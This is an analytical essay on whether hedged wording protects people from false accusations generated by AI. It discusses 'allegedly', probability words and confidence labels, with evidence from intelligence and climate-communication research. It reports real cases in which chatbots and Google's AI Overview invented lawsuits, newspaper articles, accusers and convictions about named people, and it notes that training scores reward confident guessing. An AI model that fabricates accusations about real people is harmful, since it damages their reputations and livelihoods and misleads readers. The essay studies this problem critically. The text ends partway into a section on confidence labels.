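# Does hedged language protect people from AI-generated accusations?

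## Kinds of hedge and what each would have to do

Chatbots and AI search summaries answer questions about named people, and some of those answers accuse the person of a crime or misconduct that never happened. An invented accusation is a damaging claim about a real person that a language model (the program that produces a chatbot's text) generated and that no source supports. Many of these accusations are softened with "allegedly" or "there are indications that", or appear on a page with small print reading "AI can make mistakes". Linguists call this a hedge, meaning any wording that weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim. Newspapers and police spokesmen hedged accusations long before chatbots existed, but it is less clear whether a hedge protects anybody when a machine invented the accusation. The answer depends on the kind of hedge and on who is being protected.

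### One accusation, five wordings

Take Delphine Orrick, the fictional treasurer of a fictional swimming club. She has stolen nothing, and nobody has ever said that she did. A parent at the club asks a chatbot about her, and the false answer could come back in any of these forms:

- Flat assertion: "Delphine Orrick stole money from the club."
- Attribution hedge: "Delphine Orrick allegedly stole money from the club."
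- Probability word: "Delphine Orrick probably stole money from the club."
- Confidence label: "Delphine Orrick stole money from the club (low confidence)."
- Flat assertion under a general warning: "Delphine Orrick stole money from the club", with "AI can make mistakes" at the foot of the window.

The unhedged version commits the speaker to the most. Benton and van Elswyk (2020) argue in *Hedged Assertion* that a speaker who states something outright presents herself as knowing it. Part of their evidence is that "She stole the money, but I don't know that she did" sounds odd, while "Perhaps she stole the money, but I don't know" sounds normal. Some philosophers hold that stating something outright requires only belief or reasonable belief. On any of these views, the parent can fairly ask what the statement is based on, and a speaker with no answer is at fault.

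An attribution hedge, such as "allegedly", "reportedly" or "is accused of", assigns the claim to someone else. Ifantidou (1994), in *Evidentials and Relevance*, classes "allegedly" as a hearsay expression, and hearsay wording reduces the speaker's commitment more than most hedges do. Van Elswyk points out in *Hedged testimony* that a speaker can report having heard something and add that she does not believe it. By contrast, "I conclude that she did it, but I don't believe it" makes no sense. AnderBois discusses an example from Cuzco Quechua, a language with a grammatical marker for reported information, in which the speaker passes on a report and then denies it. So "allegedly" may commit the speaker to nothing about the theft, but it still commits her to the existence of an allegation, and there is none in Orrick's case.

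A probability word, such as "possibly" or "likely", indicates how likely a claim is to be true. Van Elswyk's rule is that a speaker may use such a word only if she is actually in the position it signals. "Probably" therefore requires evidence that makes the theft more likely than not. "Possibly" requires only that her evidence doesn't rule out the theft, which is true for nearly any treasurer with a key to the cash box. Van Elswyk adds that words of possibility also direct attention, and can make a hearer aware of a possibility for the first time. This helps the hearer in ordinary conversation, but it seems unlikely to help a treasurer whom nobody had suspected.

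A confidence label rates the evidence behind a judgement, not how likely the judgement is to be true. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules for US intelligence analysts from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), applies likelihood to the event and confidence to the basis for the judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources. Suppose that money really had gone missing, that only two people had keys, and that the records were complete. An analyst could then have high confidence in the judgement that each of them had about an even chance of having taken it. Because readers easily confuse the two scales, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Analysts must also explain what their uncertainty rests on. According to NIU, the US National Intelligence University, the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons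 programmes was among those that contained unexplained confidence language. A speaker who adds only "low confidence" after Orrick's name repeats that fault, admitting that the evidence is thin without describing it, and also gives no probability.

A general warning is a notice that covers every output and is not attached to any particular claim. It barely fits the definition of a hedge, because the sentence about Orrick is worded exactly as it would be without the notice, and the same notice would appear under a correct answer about the boiling point of water. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, describes ChatGPT's notice as "independent of model responses". Similarly, van Elswyk does not count prefaces like "don't hold me to this" as hedges, because speakers use them to try to reduce their responsibility but leave the claim at full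 strength.

All of this describes human speakers, who have evidence and can be blamed. A chatbot's sentence looks the same to the parent, but it's not obvious what "probably" reports when a model generates it. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) proposes that an expression of uncertainty should mean the model would be likely to give a conflicting answer if asked again, and an expression of confidence should mean it would probably repeat itself. A provider (the company that runs the system and shows its output to users) could at least test this, but the parent would learn much less about a theft from the model's consistency than from evidence.

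### Why models produce false statements about people

A language model learns which sentences are plausible, and a plausible sentence about a person can easily be false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his dissertation, and each gave a fluent answer with the wrong title and year. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn, so the particular date has to appear in its training text, preferably often. The paper shows that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Facts about most private people are more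 like these rarely mentioned birthdays than like facts about a head of state, which appear often.

Later training doesn't remove the problem, partly because of how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so training on their ratings also rewards flat assertion. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists a more pessimistic account alongside these, a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid such errors on every possible input.

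Mixing up people can also lead to the same result. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) collected 500 names that Wikipedia lists as ambiguous, each shared by an average of 4.6 entries, and showed that models asked for a biography will combine facts about different people with the same name. Each fact may be true of someone, but the person described does not exist. If another D. Orrick had been convicted of theft, a model could attribute that conviction to the treasurer. Court reporters and witnesses may face a similar risk even without a namesake, because their names appear in print next to other people's crimes.

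### Three protections

When people say that a hedge protects against a false accusation, they may mean that it keeps the reader from forming a false belief, the accused person from being harmed, or the provider from being held legally liable. Orrick's case shows that these protections are only loosely connected, although one might expect a reader who isn't fooled to do no harm and a company that does no harm to owe nothing.

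Suppose the parent reads "possibly" as intended and concludes that the accusation is probably false, but still votes for a different treasurer at the next club meeting to avoid the risk. Orrick loses her post over a theft that never happened, even though the hedge kept the parent from believing in it. Now suppose the parent reads the unhedged version and believes every word, but lives in another country, never mentions it and forgets the club exists. Orrick suffers nothing from that false belief.

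Liability can vary independently of both. A parent may have stopped noticing the small print under the chat window long ago and fully believe the false accusation, while the provider's lawyers cite that small print as a defence. Or the parent might read "allegedly", ring the club, learn that there was never any allegation and drop the matter. The provider could still face a claim, since defamation law often treats someone who repeats an accusation as if they had made it. A provider that reports success with hedging should be able to say which of the three it has measured.

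### The case for hedging

Van Elswyk gives the best account of why hedging is attractive. If a speaker has some evidence for a claim but doesn't know it to be true, and she cannot hedge, she must either state it outright and mislead her hearer about how much she knows, or keep quiet and withhold something useful. Van Elswyk calls this the silence/deception dilemma. A hedge lets her share the information while warning the hearer that it is weak. There is some evidence that listeners appreciate this. In a 2007 experiment by Tenney and colleagues, which van Elswyk cites, people found inaccurate speakers more believable if they had expressed hesitation than if they had been confident.

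Yona and colleagues apply the argument to language models. They propose reserving the word "hallucination" for confident errors and treating a wrong answer with a suitable hedge as a hypothesis for the user to consider. A model can then give an uncertain answer with a hedge instead of refusing to answer or answering confidently.

Hedging also lets a system report accusations that are real. If the club's auditor had instead accused Orrick of taking money, and she denied it and no court had ruled, the parents would have good reason to want to know. Stating as fact that she took it would go beyond the evidence, and silence would keep the accusation from them. "The auditor has accused Orrick, and she denies it" would be accurate in every part. OpenAI gives its models a comparable example about the motives for a corporate takeover. The approved answer cites reports and adds that neither company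 has confirmed them. OpenAI rejects both an answer that states the motives as fact and one that dismisses everything as speculation. A system that left out every unproven accusation would be useless for following the news, and it would benefit people who had done what they were accused of.

What works for the auditor's accusation may not work for an invented one. The October 2025 version of the same OpenAI document ranks possible answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. (OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a further revision in August 2026.) By that ranking, giving no answer about Orrick is better than making a hedged false claim, but a model that could tell whether its claim was true would have little need of the ranking. The passage on when to express uncertainty also judges an error by its consequences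 for the user, not for a third party such as Orrick.

For a hedge to protect her, or even the parent, four things have to be true:

1. The hedge falls on the claims that are doubtful.
2. Readers understand it as the provider meant it.
3. It lowers their belief enough to change what they do.
4. It stays attached when readers remember the claim or pass it on.

To help the parent, a hedge has to separate true answers from false ones, which is harder than it sounds. Developers often aim for calibration, the match between stated certainty and how often the claims turn out true. But a model that attached "60 percent sure" to every answer, and was right 60 percent of the time, would be perfectly calibrated and would not help the parent decide which answers to doubt. On a standard score for separating true answers from false ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Yona and colleagues find that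 published methods mostly land between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, a model scoring 0.71 would have to withhold 52 percent of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25 to 5 percent.

They use these numbers to argue for hedging over silence, and for trivia questions the argument is persuasive. But there is so much overlap that some true statements will be hedged and some false ones won't be. Errors that a model makes with full confidence get no hedge, and the authors accept that only better knowledge can fix those. They also consider only questions with clear factual answers, which leaves out contested claims, and accusations are very often contested.

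According to van Elswyk's theory, a hearer is entitled to believe nothing stronger than the speaker signalled. Whether readers actually limit their beliefs in this way has to be tested by experiment. ODNI publishes a key in which "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent. Chatbot users have no such key. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, its models should avoid percentages unless someone asks for them, and prefer phrases like "I think" and "it might be".

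Say the treasurer looks after £10,000, and picking a different candidate would take £100 worth of the club's time and effort. A parent who weighs only the money will avoid Orrick if the probability of theft is above 1 percent, because the expected loss is then more than £100. The weakest term on the intelligence scale, "almost no chance", covers 1 to 5 percent, so a reader could take even that phrase exactly as intended and still turn her down. Where a replacement is easy to find, as with job applicants, tenants or babysitters, a hedge would have to lower the reader's belief in the accusation to very near zero to protect the accused.

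The hedge also has to be kept when the parent repeats the chatbot's answer. If the chatbot said "possibly" and the parent falsely tells a neighbour that Orrick stole from the club, then on van Elswyk's account the parent alone must answer for the stronger claim. The original speaker has to defend only "possibly". That may well be a fair way to divide the blame, but it doesn't help Orrick, who now has an unhedged accusation against her going round the club.

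## What "allegedly" means when nobody made the allegation

A speaker who uses "allegedly" claims that somebody has made an allegation, but not that the allegation is true. This is clear when the word follows "if". Suppose a club's rules say that a treasurer must resign if she has stolen money, and that the committee must inspect the books if she has allegedly stolen money. The committee must inspect the books as soon as somebody accuses her, even mistakenly, but not before. Orrick's solicitor would contradict himself if he wrote "She allegedly stole the money, but nobody has ever alleged it".

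Other attribution hedges differ mainly in what they require. "Reportedly" requires a report, and "according to recent news reports" requires several recent ones. "Is accused of" suggests that the accuser still stands by the accusation. Each phrase makes a factual claim about what other people have said, and a model can get that claim wrong like any other fact.

### A real accusation, correctly reported

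If the club's auditor has accused Orrick of stealing, "allegedly" is accurate, but it doesn't identify the accuser. It would be just as accurate if her only accuser were an anonymous account on a village message board. Naming the auditor takes a few more words and lets the parent judge how credible the accuser is.

A report can misstate an accusation even when someone really did accuse the person it names. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, describes two American cases in which the plaintiffs claim, so far without proof, that AI summaries of published documents overstated the allegations in them. Newspapers have long faced the same complaint. If the auditor had accused Orrick only of losing receipts, "Orrick allegedly stole money" would be false, even though the auditor did accuse her of something.

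### An accusation against somebody else

Suppose the police in another town have accused a different D. Orrick of theft. "D. Orrick allegedly stole money" is true of that person, but it is a false answer to a parent's question about the treasurer, because nobody has accused the treasurer.

In September 2024, employees of Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, found a false report about the company in Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary that can appear above search results. The company later sued Google, and its *Summons* (2025) quotes the overview as beginning "According to recent news reports, Wolf River Electric is currently facing a lawsuit". The overview said the state's attorney general was suing the company over "allegations of deceptive sales practices", but there was no such lawsuit.

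The attorney general had not accused Wolf River of deception in court, and none of the pages that Google cited reported that he had. A cautious newspaper lawyer might still have approved the wording, because it attributes the claim of deception to allegations, the allegations to the attorney general, and the news of the lawsuit to reporters.

The attorney general had sued other firms, naming ten parties in the solar business in April 2022 and four solar lenders in March 2024, but neither lawsuit named Wolf River Electric. Google's summary linked to four web pages as support. According to Wolf River, two of them, the attorney general's own announcement and a local news story about it, never mention the company. The other two were a newspaper article and a customer's review, and neither reported a lawsuit by the attorney general against Wolf River. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit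 Against Google* (2026) reports a similar, still unproven complaint by James Keene, who is also suing Google. He says an AI Overview attributed a false statement about him to a Wikipedia article that did not contain it.

Other searches for Wolf River brought up other versions of the false story, each with the attorney general as the accuser. One dated the non-existent lawsuit to 2022 and another to March 2024. A third listed Wolf River, which does not lend money, among lenders the attorney general had sued, and mentioned court judgments returning over $300,000 to consumers.

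Customers who left gave the lawsuit as their reason. In March 2025, by the company's account, one cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive had explained that Google's text was false. A non-profit organisation dropped two projects together worth about $174,000, citing "several lawsuits in the last year". These customers could have left without believing that Wolf River had deceived anybody, since it is reasonable to avoid a contractor that the state is suing, even if the state might lose. The damage therefore probably came from the claim that the state was suing, which Google's text stated as fact.

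Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong*, a news report on this and similar cases, puts the cancelled contracts named in the complaint at $388,000. The chief executive told the paper that competitors were bringing up the false story in meetings with potential clients. Google's spokesman said that mistakes can happen with any new technology and that Google had acted quickly to fix this one. But the paper found a search that still returned the false claim that the attorney general was suing Wolf River.

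The case has moved slowly. Wolf River served its claim in March 2025 with a letter that put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, and it later estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. Google moved the case to federal court that June. In January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's courts because Google had missed a 30-day deadline, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). That ruling decided only which court should hear the case, and the loss figures are still Wolf River's own. Eugene Volokh, the law professor who founded the blog, considers the case considerably stronger than some earlier ones, partly because the company can point to particular customers.

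The same kind of error affected three other people, but without any hedge. Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, had reported on criminal trials around Tübingen for many years. In 2024 he entered his name into Microsoft's Copilot, and it falsely described him as the offender in cases he had covered. The German broadcaster SWR reported that local prosecutors rejected his criminal complaint because no person had written the statements. Microsoft removed the false answers after a data protection authority stepped in, but they reappeared within days. The crimes and convictions were real, but Copilot connected Bernklau with them because his byline was on the articles.

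Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had also been close to a real crime. Years earlier, he had reported a bribery scheme at the banknote-printing company where he worked to the authorities. ChatGPT falsely described him as one of the guilty, which he learned from members of the public. According to Reuters, his lawyers wrote to OpenAI in March 2023 and gave it 28 days to correct the error. He later dropped the matter without suing.

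Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Nova Scotia, had no connection with the crimes. In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax, confronted him with an AI Overview that falsely stated he had convictions for sexual offences. The Canadian radio station CKOM reported that the First Nation cancelled his concert and later apologised publicly. National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026) reports that community members had complained before the cancellation. Canadian newspapers traced the error to another man with the same surname. MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario for $1.5 million in February 2026 but ended the case on 29 July, before any court had ruled on it, according to Powless's *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (2026).

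Adding "allegedly" to these three answers would not have made them true, because nobody had alleged that Bernklau, Hood or MacIsaac committed the crimes in question. To say that someone has a conviction is to report a court's decision. "Allegedly convicted" would still refer to a conviction that didn't exist, and would also falsely imply that someone had reported one.

### No accusation at all

In the cases so far, the model misplaced a real accusation, but sometimes no accusation exists. In 2023 Volokh asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools, and requested at least five examples with quotations from newspaper articles. One answer falsely reported that a former student had accused Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, of harassment. It cited a *Washington Post* article, with a quotation and a date.

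The article does not exist. Turley wrote in *USA Today* that no student had ever accused him of harassment, and that he had never taught at the university named in the answer. He learned of the answer only because Volokh emailed him.

ChatGPT's answer took this form partly because Volokh had asked for quotations from newspapers. A plausible answer had to include a newspaper article, so ChatGPT generated one. The student, the complaint and the article are details a reader would expect in a true report of such an accusation. A model that has learned how careful journalists write about misconduct can reproduce their cautious wording without having any sources.

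In October 2025, US senator Marsha Blackburn complained to Google's chief executive about Gemma, a family of models that Google releases for developers. Someone had asked Gemma whether anybody had accused Blackburn of a serious crime, and it falsely answered yes. It attributed the accusation to an invented accuser, and Fortune's *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her* (2025) reports her statement that the answer also linked to fake news articles. Castro (2025), in *What Senator Blackburn Gets Wrong About Google's AI*, disputes her wider conclusions about political bias but agrees that no such accusation exists.

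Because the question was about accusations rather than guilt, Gemma could answer it falsely without stating that Blackburn had done anything. A developer who checked only whether the model had presented an unproven crime as fact would have passed this answer.

Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. It said non-developers had been asking the model factual questions, which it had not intended, and it kept Gemma available to developers through other channels, according to Outlook Business' *Google pulls Gemma from AI Studio*. In a second letter, quoted in the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), Blackburn rejected Google's argument that such errors are unavoidable in language models. Her evidence was that Gemini, Google's main consumer model, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question. One good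 answer is weak evidence that Google can prevent these errors in general, but it does suggest that this one was avoidable.

OpenAI eventually dealt with the false accusations against Turley and Hood by blocking their names rather than hedging. In December 2024 *Ars Technica* reported that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to produce either man's name. This prevented new false accusations, but it also kept people from using ChatGPT to read about Turley's legal commentary, Hood's work as mayor, or anyone else with the same name.

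### How an invented accusation acquires real accusers

An "allegedly" that starts out false can become true later. Some of Google's false summaries about Wolf River Electric advised readers to contact the attorney general's office if they thought the company had misled them. Wolf River says several customers filed complaints because of Google's text. If that is right, "customers have complained to the attorney general about Wolf River" is now an accurate sentence. Someone on Reddit also falsely wrote that the attorney general was suing the company, so a real person has now made that claim in public.

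The accusation against Turley spread in a similar way. The *Washington Post* found that Microsoft's Bing chatbot repeated it after Turley had publicly denied it, and that Bing's cited sources included Turley's own article about being falsely accused.

A provider therefore has to check both that an allegation exists online and that it came from someone who did not get it from a chatbot. The second is hard to establish for an anonymous post, but some other checks are easy. A program that searched the four pages Google cited for the words "Wolf River" would have rejected two of them. Checking whether the other two reported a lawsuit against the company would have taken more work, but a person could have done it in a few minutes.

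### Wording and consequence

The six cases divide evenly between false reports of an accusation and flat false assertions.

| Accused | Wording of the false output | Who came across it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf River Electric | Reported lawsuit over "allegations", credited to news reports | Customers | Cancelled contracts; case returned to state court |
| Jonathan Turley | Reported accusation, credited to an invented newspaper article | A law professor who was testing ChatGPT | Public denial; no lawsuit |
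| Marsha Blackburn | Reported accusation, credited to an invented accuser | The senator | Google removed the model from one website |
| Martin Bernklau | Flat assertion | Bernklau himself | Prosecutors rejected his complaint |
| Brian Hood | Flat assertion | Members of the public | Lawyers' letter; no lawsuit |
| Ashley MacIsaac | Flat assertion | Members of a First Nation | Cancelled concert and later apology; he ended his lawsuit |

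One case in each group led to a reported loss of business, and in both cases the readers were deciding whether to hire the accused. Turley's reader was a colleague who checked the accusation, and Bernklau was looking himself up. Who reads an accusation, and what they are about to do, may matter more than the wording. Six cases this different can't settle that. Testing the effect of the wording would require showing similar readers the same accusation with and without the hedge.

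The cases also can't show how often this happens. They became known because the accusations were serious and the accused could make themselves heard. The accused were a senator, a mayor, a law professor, a journalist, a well-known musician and the largest solar contractor in its state. Someone less prominent would have more trouble getting press coverage. Lawsuits are a poor measure too. The Volokh Conspiracy had counted nine American claims over AI libel by June 2026, and each required a plaintiff who had discovered the output and could find a lawyer.

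Discovery often depended on luck. MacIsaac learned of the false summary because the First Nation told him why it was cancelling. If the organisers had read it before booking him, they could have invited another fiddler, and he would never have known. Cases where the hedge works also go unreported, because a reader who sees "allegedly" and dismisses the accusation has no reason to tell anyone. The collection therefore leaves out many of the cases where the hedge failed and nearly all of those where it worked.

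### Does "may have" avoid the problem?

A defender of hedging could fairly reply that this argument applies only to words like "allegedly". "Orrick may have stolen money from the club" mentions no accuser, so the lack of one does not make it false. A provider that replaced every unsupported "allegedly" with "may have" would publish fewer false statements.

But "may have", like "possibly", requires so little evidence that it would be just as accurate about the parent asking. Orrick may also have set fire to a boathouse, but nobody would mention that when asked about her, because nothing suggests it. Saying that she may have stolen money therefore implies a reason for naming her and that crime, such as a gap in the accounts or a rumour at the pool. This implication is weaker than what "allegedly" asserts, and the speaker can take it back without contradiction by adding "though I have no particular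 reason to think so", but the parent would then wonder why the speaker had mentioned it.

A chatbot may suggest that Orrick took money because treasurers and missing money often appear together in the text it learned from. Or the suggestion may come from the question itself. If the parent asks whether Orrick has ever taken money from the club, and the model replies that she may have, the reply repeats the parent's own suspicion.

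"There are indications that Orrick stole money" falls between the two. It names no accuser, but it asserts that indications exist. If there are none, it is false in the same way as "allegedly".

"May have" is also harder to disprove than "allegedly." The parent can call the club, ask whether anyone has accused Orrick, and learn that nobody has. Wolf River can point to the list of companies the attorney general actually sued. Orrick would have much more trouble showing that she could not have taken any money during her years as treasurer, and "may have" remains accurate until she does.

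## What readers take "possible", "likely" and "low confidence" to mean

"Orrick may have stolen money" can be accurate and still mislead the parent if the parent takes it as a stronger claim than the speaker meant. For more than sixty years, researchers have measured how people understand such words. Most of the measurements come from intelligence analysis and climate science, where experts have to report uncertain conclusions to governments and the public.

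### "Serious possibility"

In March 1951 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that a Soviet-bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a few days later a senior State Department official asked him what odds the board had meant. Kent replied that he personally put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean something much less likely.

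Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind. One said about 20 to 80, another said 80 to 20, and the rest were somewhere in between. They had agreed on a phrase but not on whether an attack would probably happen. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent began to wonder what the board had really agreed on in the others.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, decided that analysts should write "possible" only when they could not give odds, and should never modify it with words like "serious" or "barely". Kent gave the example of a race with ten horses, one of which has three legs. It is possible that any of them will win, but the odds against the three-legged horse are overwhelming, and someone who knows this should give the odds. He also warned that readers would stop noticing the word if analysts kept using it for possibilities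 that hardly mattered.

Kent wanted a short scale for everything else. He and Foster first assigned numbers to 11 phrases, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support. So they started again from the numbers and settled on five levels. "Probable" meant 75 percent, give or take about 12, and "almost certainly not" meant 7 percent, give or take about 5. Kent wanted readers to understand that even "almost certainly not" left an appreciable chance that the event would happen.

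Kent eventually gave up trying to get the agencies to adopt the scale. Some of his colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought that writing about politics could convey only a general impression. They pointed out that many readers are poets too, and will miss a precise meaning however hard the writer works on it. Kent agreed, and said he deplored it. Meanwhile, other specialists were using "possible" in their own ways. Military attachés rated reports in the middle of their scale "possibly true", and photo-interpreters called an identification "possible" when they thought it more likely than the alternatives.

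Kent also objected to wording much like "there are indications that Orrick stole money". Analysts who wrote that something "suggests" or "indicates" a conclusion almost never explained what had given them the idea, or how much weight it deserved. He thought "reportedly" was worse, because the reports that reached his office every day ranged from almost certainly true to almost certainly nonsense, and a reader who saw only that word could not know which kind of report the analyst had used.

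### Putting numbers on the words

The CIA's journal followed Kent's article with a survey by David Wark, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, which found general agreement about "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement about the other expressions. More than a decade later, a US defence handbook described a test on 23 NATO officers, from squadron leader to lieutenant general. They read sentences about a Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that differed only in the qualifier, such as "highly likely" or "we believe", and gave a percentage for each. The handbook, as quoted in the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*, concluded that the officers knew Kent's scale but did not follow it. Publishing a scale therefore doesn't guarantee that people who have read it will use it.

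In its own 2019 survey, the university asked 123 people, mostly undergraduates, about the same words. The middle half of the answers ran from 65 to 75 percent for "likely" and from 10 to 30 percent for "unlikely". Neither group was asked about "possibly", but a survey of 1,700 people by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin included the similar phrase "real possibility". *Vague verbiage in forecasting* reports that most people's answers ranged from about 20 to 80 percent, the same spread that Kent had found on his board.

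A more recent and much larger dataset, Kucharski's *CAPphrase*, contains answers from over 5,000 people who took an online quiz. They put percentages on 19 phrases and also compared phrases in pairs. Kucharski included the comparisons because earlier datasets had mostly recorded only percentages (*There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*). They are useful for studying hedging because a reader may be sure that one phrase is stronger than another without having a number in mind. But people who choose to take a quiz about probability words may think about them more than most chatbot users do.

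The climate research comes closer to what a provider needs to know, because it compares what writers meant with what readers understood. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, includes a key in its reports that defines "very likely" as a probability above 90 percent, "likely" as above 66, "unlikely" as below 33 and "very unlikely" as below 10. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, some of them reworded, and asked what probability the report's writers had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also consult the key, and others saw a numerical range next to each term.

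A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70 percent. Among those who saw no numbers in the text, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33 percent, more than three times the panel's upper limit and no lower than the reading of "unlikely". Printing the numbers beside the words cut the share of readings outside the panel's ranges from 53 to 41 percent. It also lowered the median for "very unlikely" to 17 percent, still above the printed range, which was "less than 10 percent" or narrower.

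Some of these volunteers may have misread the sentences, because half of those with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a second negative. One example said it was very unlikely that heat waves would *not* become more frequent. However, the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, which is evidence against this explanation.

The main result also held in other countries. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, ran a similar test on 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, puts the total at almost 11,000 responses. In every sample, people took the panel's words to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the panel intended, and printing the numbers reduced the gap. Climate scientists worry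 that this makes strong warnings sound weak. It can also hurt an accused person, because readers take an accusation that the writer considers very unlikely to be a fair possibility.

In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested how people interpret the probability terms that US intelligence analysts use. The 924 participants, members of the public and just over half of them Australian, read sentences from real intelligence reports and gave a lowest, highest and best estimate of the probability the writer meant. One group saw only the words. A second could click through to a table of official ranges, a third could hover over a term to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

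When participants saw only the words, their ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32 percent on average. Adding the official ranges in brackets raised the overlap to 66 percent, but giving them in a table or hover text raised it only to about 40 percent, because fewer than half of the people who could look up the ranges did so, although the instructions told them how. A provider that defined its probability words on a help page should expect most users never to open it.

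Mandel and Irwin thought this scoring was too harsh (*On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, 2021). The official range for "likely" is 55 to 80 percent, and a participant who answered "60 to 75" would have scored only 60 percent overlap, even though the whole answer falls inside that range. They rescored the same data so that such an answer counted as full agreement. Agreement rose to 51 percent for words alone and 82 percent for brackets, with the table and the hover text both at about 60, so the order of the formats barely changed. In a separate experiment with 1,202 people, they found that numbers worked better than words, whether the numbers appeared alone or next to the words, and also helped people tell low probabilities from high ones (*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, 2021).

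The average reader's interpretation is sometimes close to the official one. Wintle's participants gave "unlikely" an average best estimate of 29 percent when they read it in a report, which is within the official range of 20 to 45 percent. But individual estimates varied much more than those for "likely", with a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points compared with 13. An accused person has to deal with individual readers, and some of them will take "unlikely" to mean close to even odds.

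Wintle and colleagues cite earlier findings that people interpret the same word differently depending on how serious the outcome is, and that even trained weather forecasters attach different numbers to the same phrase in different contexts. None of these experiments used an accusation against a named person, so they show how much interpretations vary, but not exactly how the parent would interpret "possibly" in a sentence about Orrick.

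Even with better definitions, two phrases that convey the same probability can lead readers to different conclusions. In an older experiment that Wintle and colleagues describe, nearly three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it had "some possibility" of being effective as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A separate group had given the two phrases the same percentage. One explanation is that positive wording makes people think of reasons why something might be true, while negative wording makes them think of reasons why it might not. If that applies to accusations, "there is some possibility that Orrick stole money" could do her more damage than "it is quite uncertain whether Orrick stole money", even if a parent reading them would give both the same probability. People hope a treatment will work, though, so the effect could be smaller for a crime.

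### The American and British scales

Intelligence agencies now use official scales much like the one Kent wanted. ODNI requires US analysts to choose from seven levels of likelihood, each with two names. For example, "very unlikely" and "highly improbable" both mean 5 to 20 percent. ODNI strongly discourages analysts from mixing the two sets of names, and those who do must add a note that the terms mean the same. The British scale, called the probability yardstick, began in Defence Intelligence in the early 2000s. The current version is in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA).

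| Kent, 1964 | ODNI | PHIA |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: up to about 5% |
| (no term) | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to under 50% |
| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: about 55–75% |
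| (no term) | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% |
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to under 100% |

Unlike the American ranges, the British ones have gaps between them. Neither scale includes "possibly", "may" or "might". PHIA's reason is that a sentence like "Y might happen" sounds like a judgement without making clear what the judgement is. The only British term that uses the word is "realistic possibility", which means just below even odds, so an analyst who wrote that there was a realistic possibility that Orrick had stolen money would be making a serious claim. Defence Intelligence says in its account of the yardstick that it has used the same terms in public posts about the war in Ukraine, and many people who read those posts will never have seen the scale.

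PHIA drew on academic research to choose its terms and ranges, aiming to match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. There is some evidence that this approach helps. Budescu describes definitions of the four climate terms that he and his colleagues derived from the way Americans used them in daily life. About 40 percent of British and Australian readings agreed with these definitions, compared with 26 percent for the IPCC's own.

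### "Low confidence"

All of these measurements concern likelihood. A confidence label instead rates the evidence behind a judgement, and much less is known about how people understand such labels. Most of the evidence comes from intelligence agencies and their readers, and it isn't encouraging.

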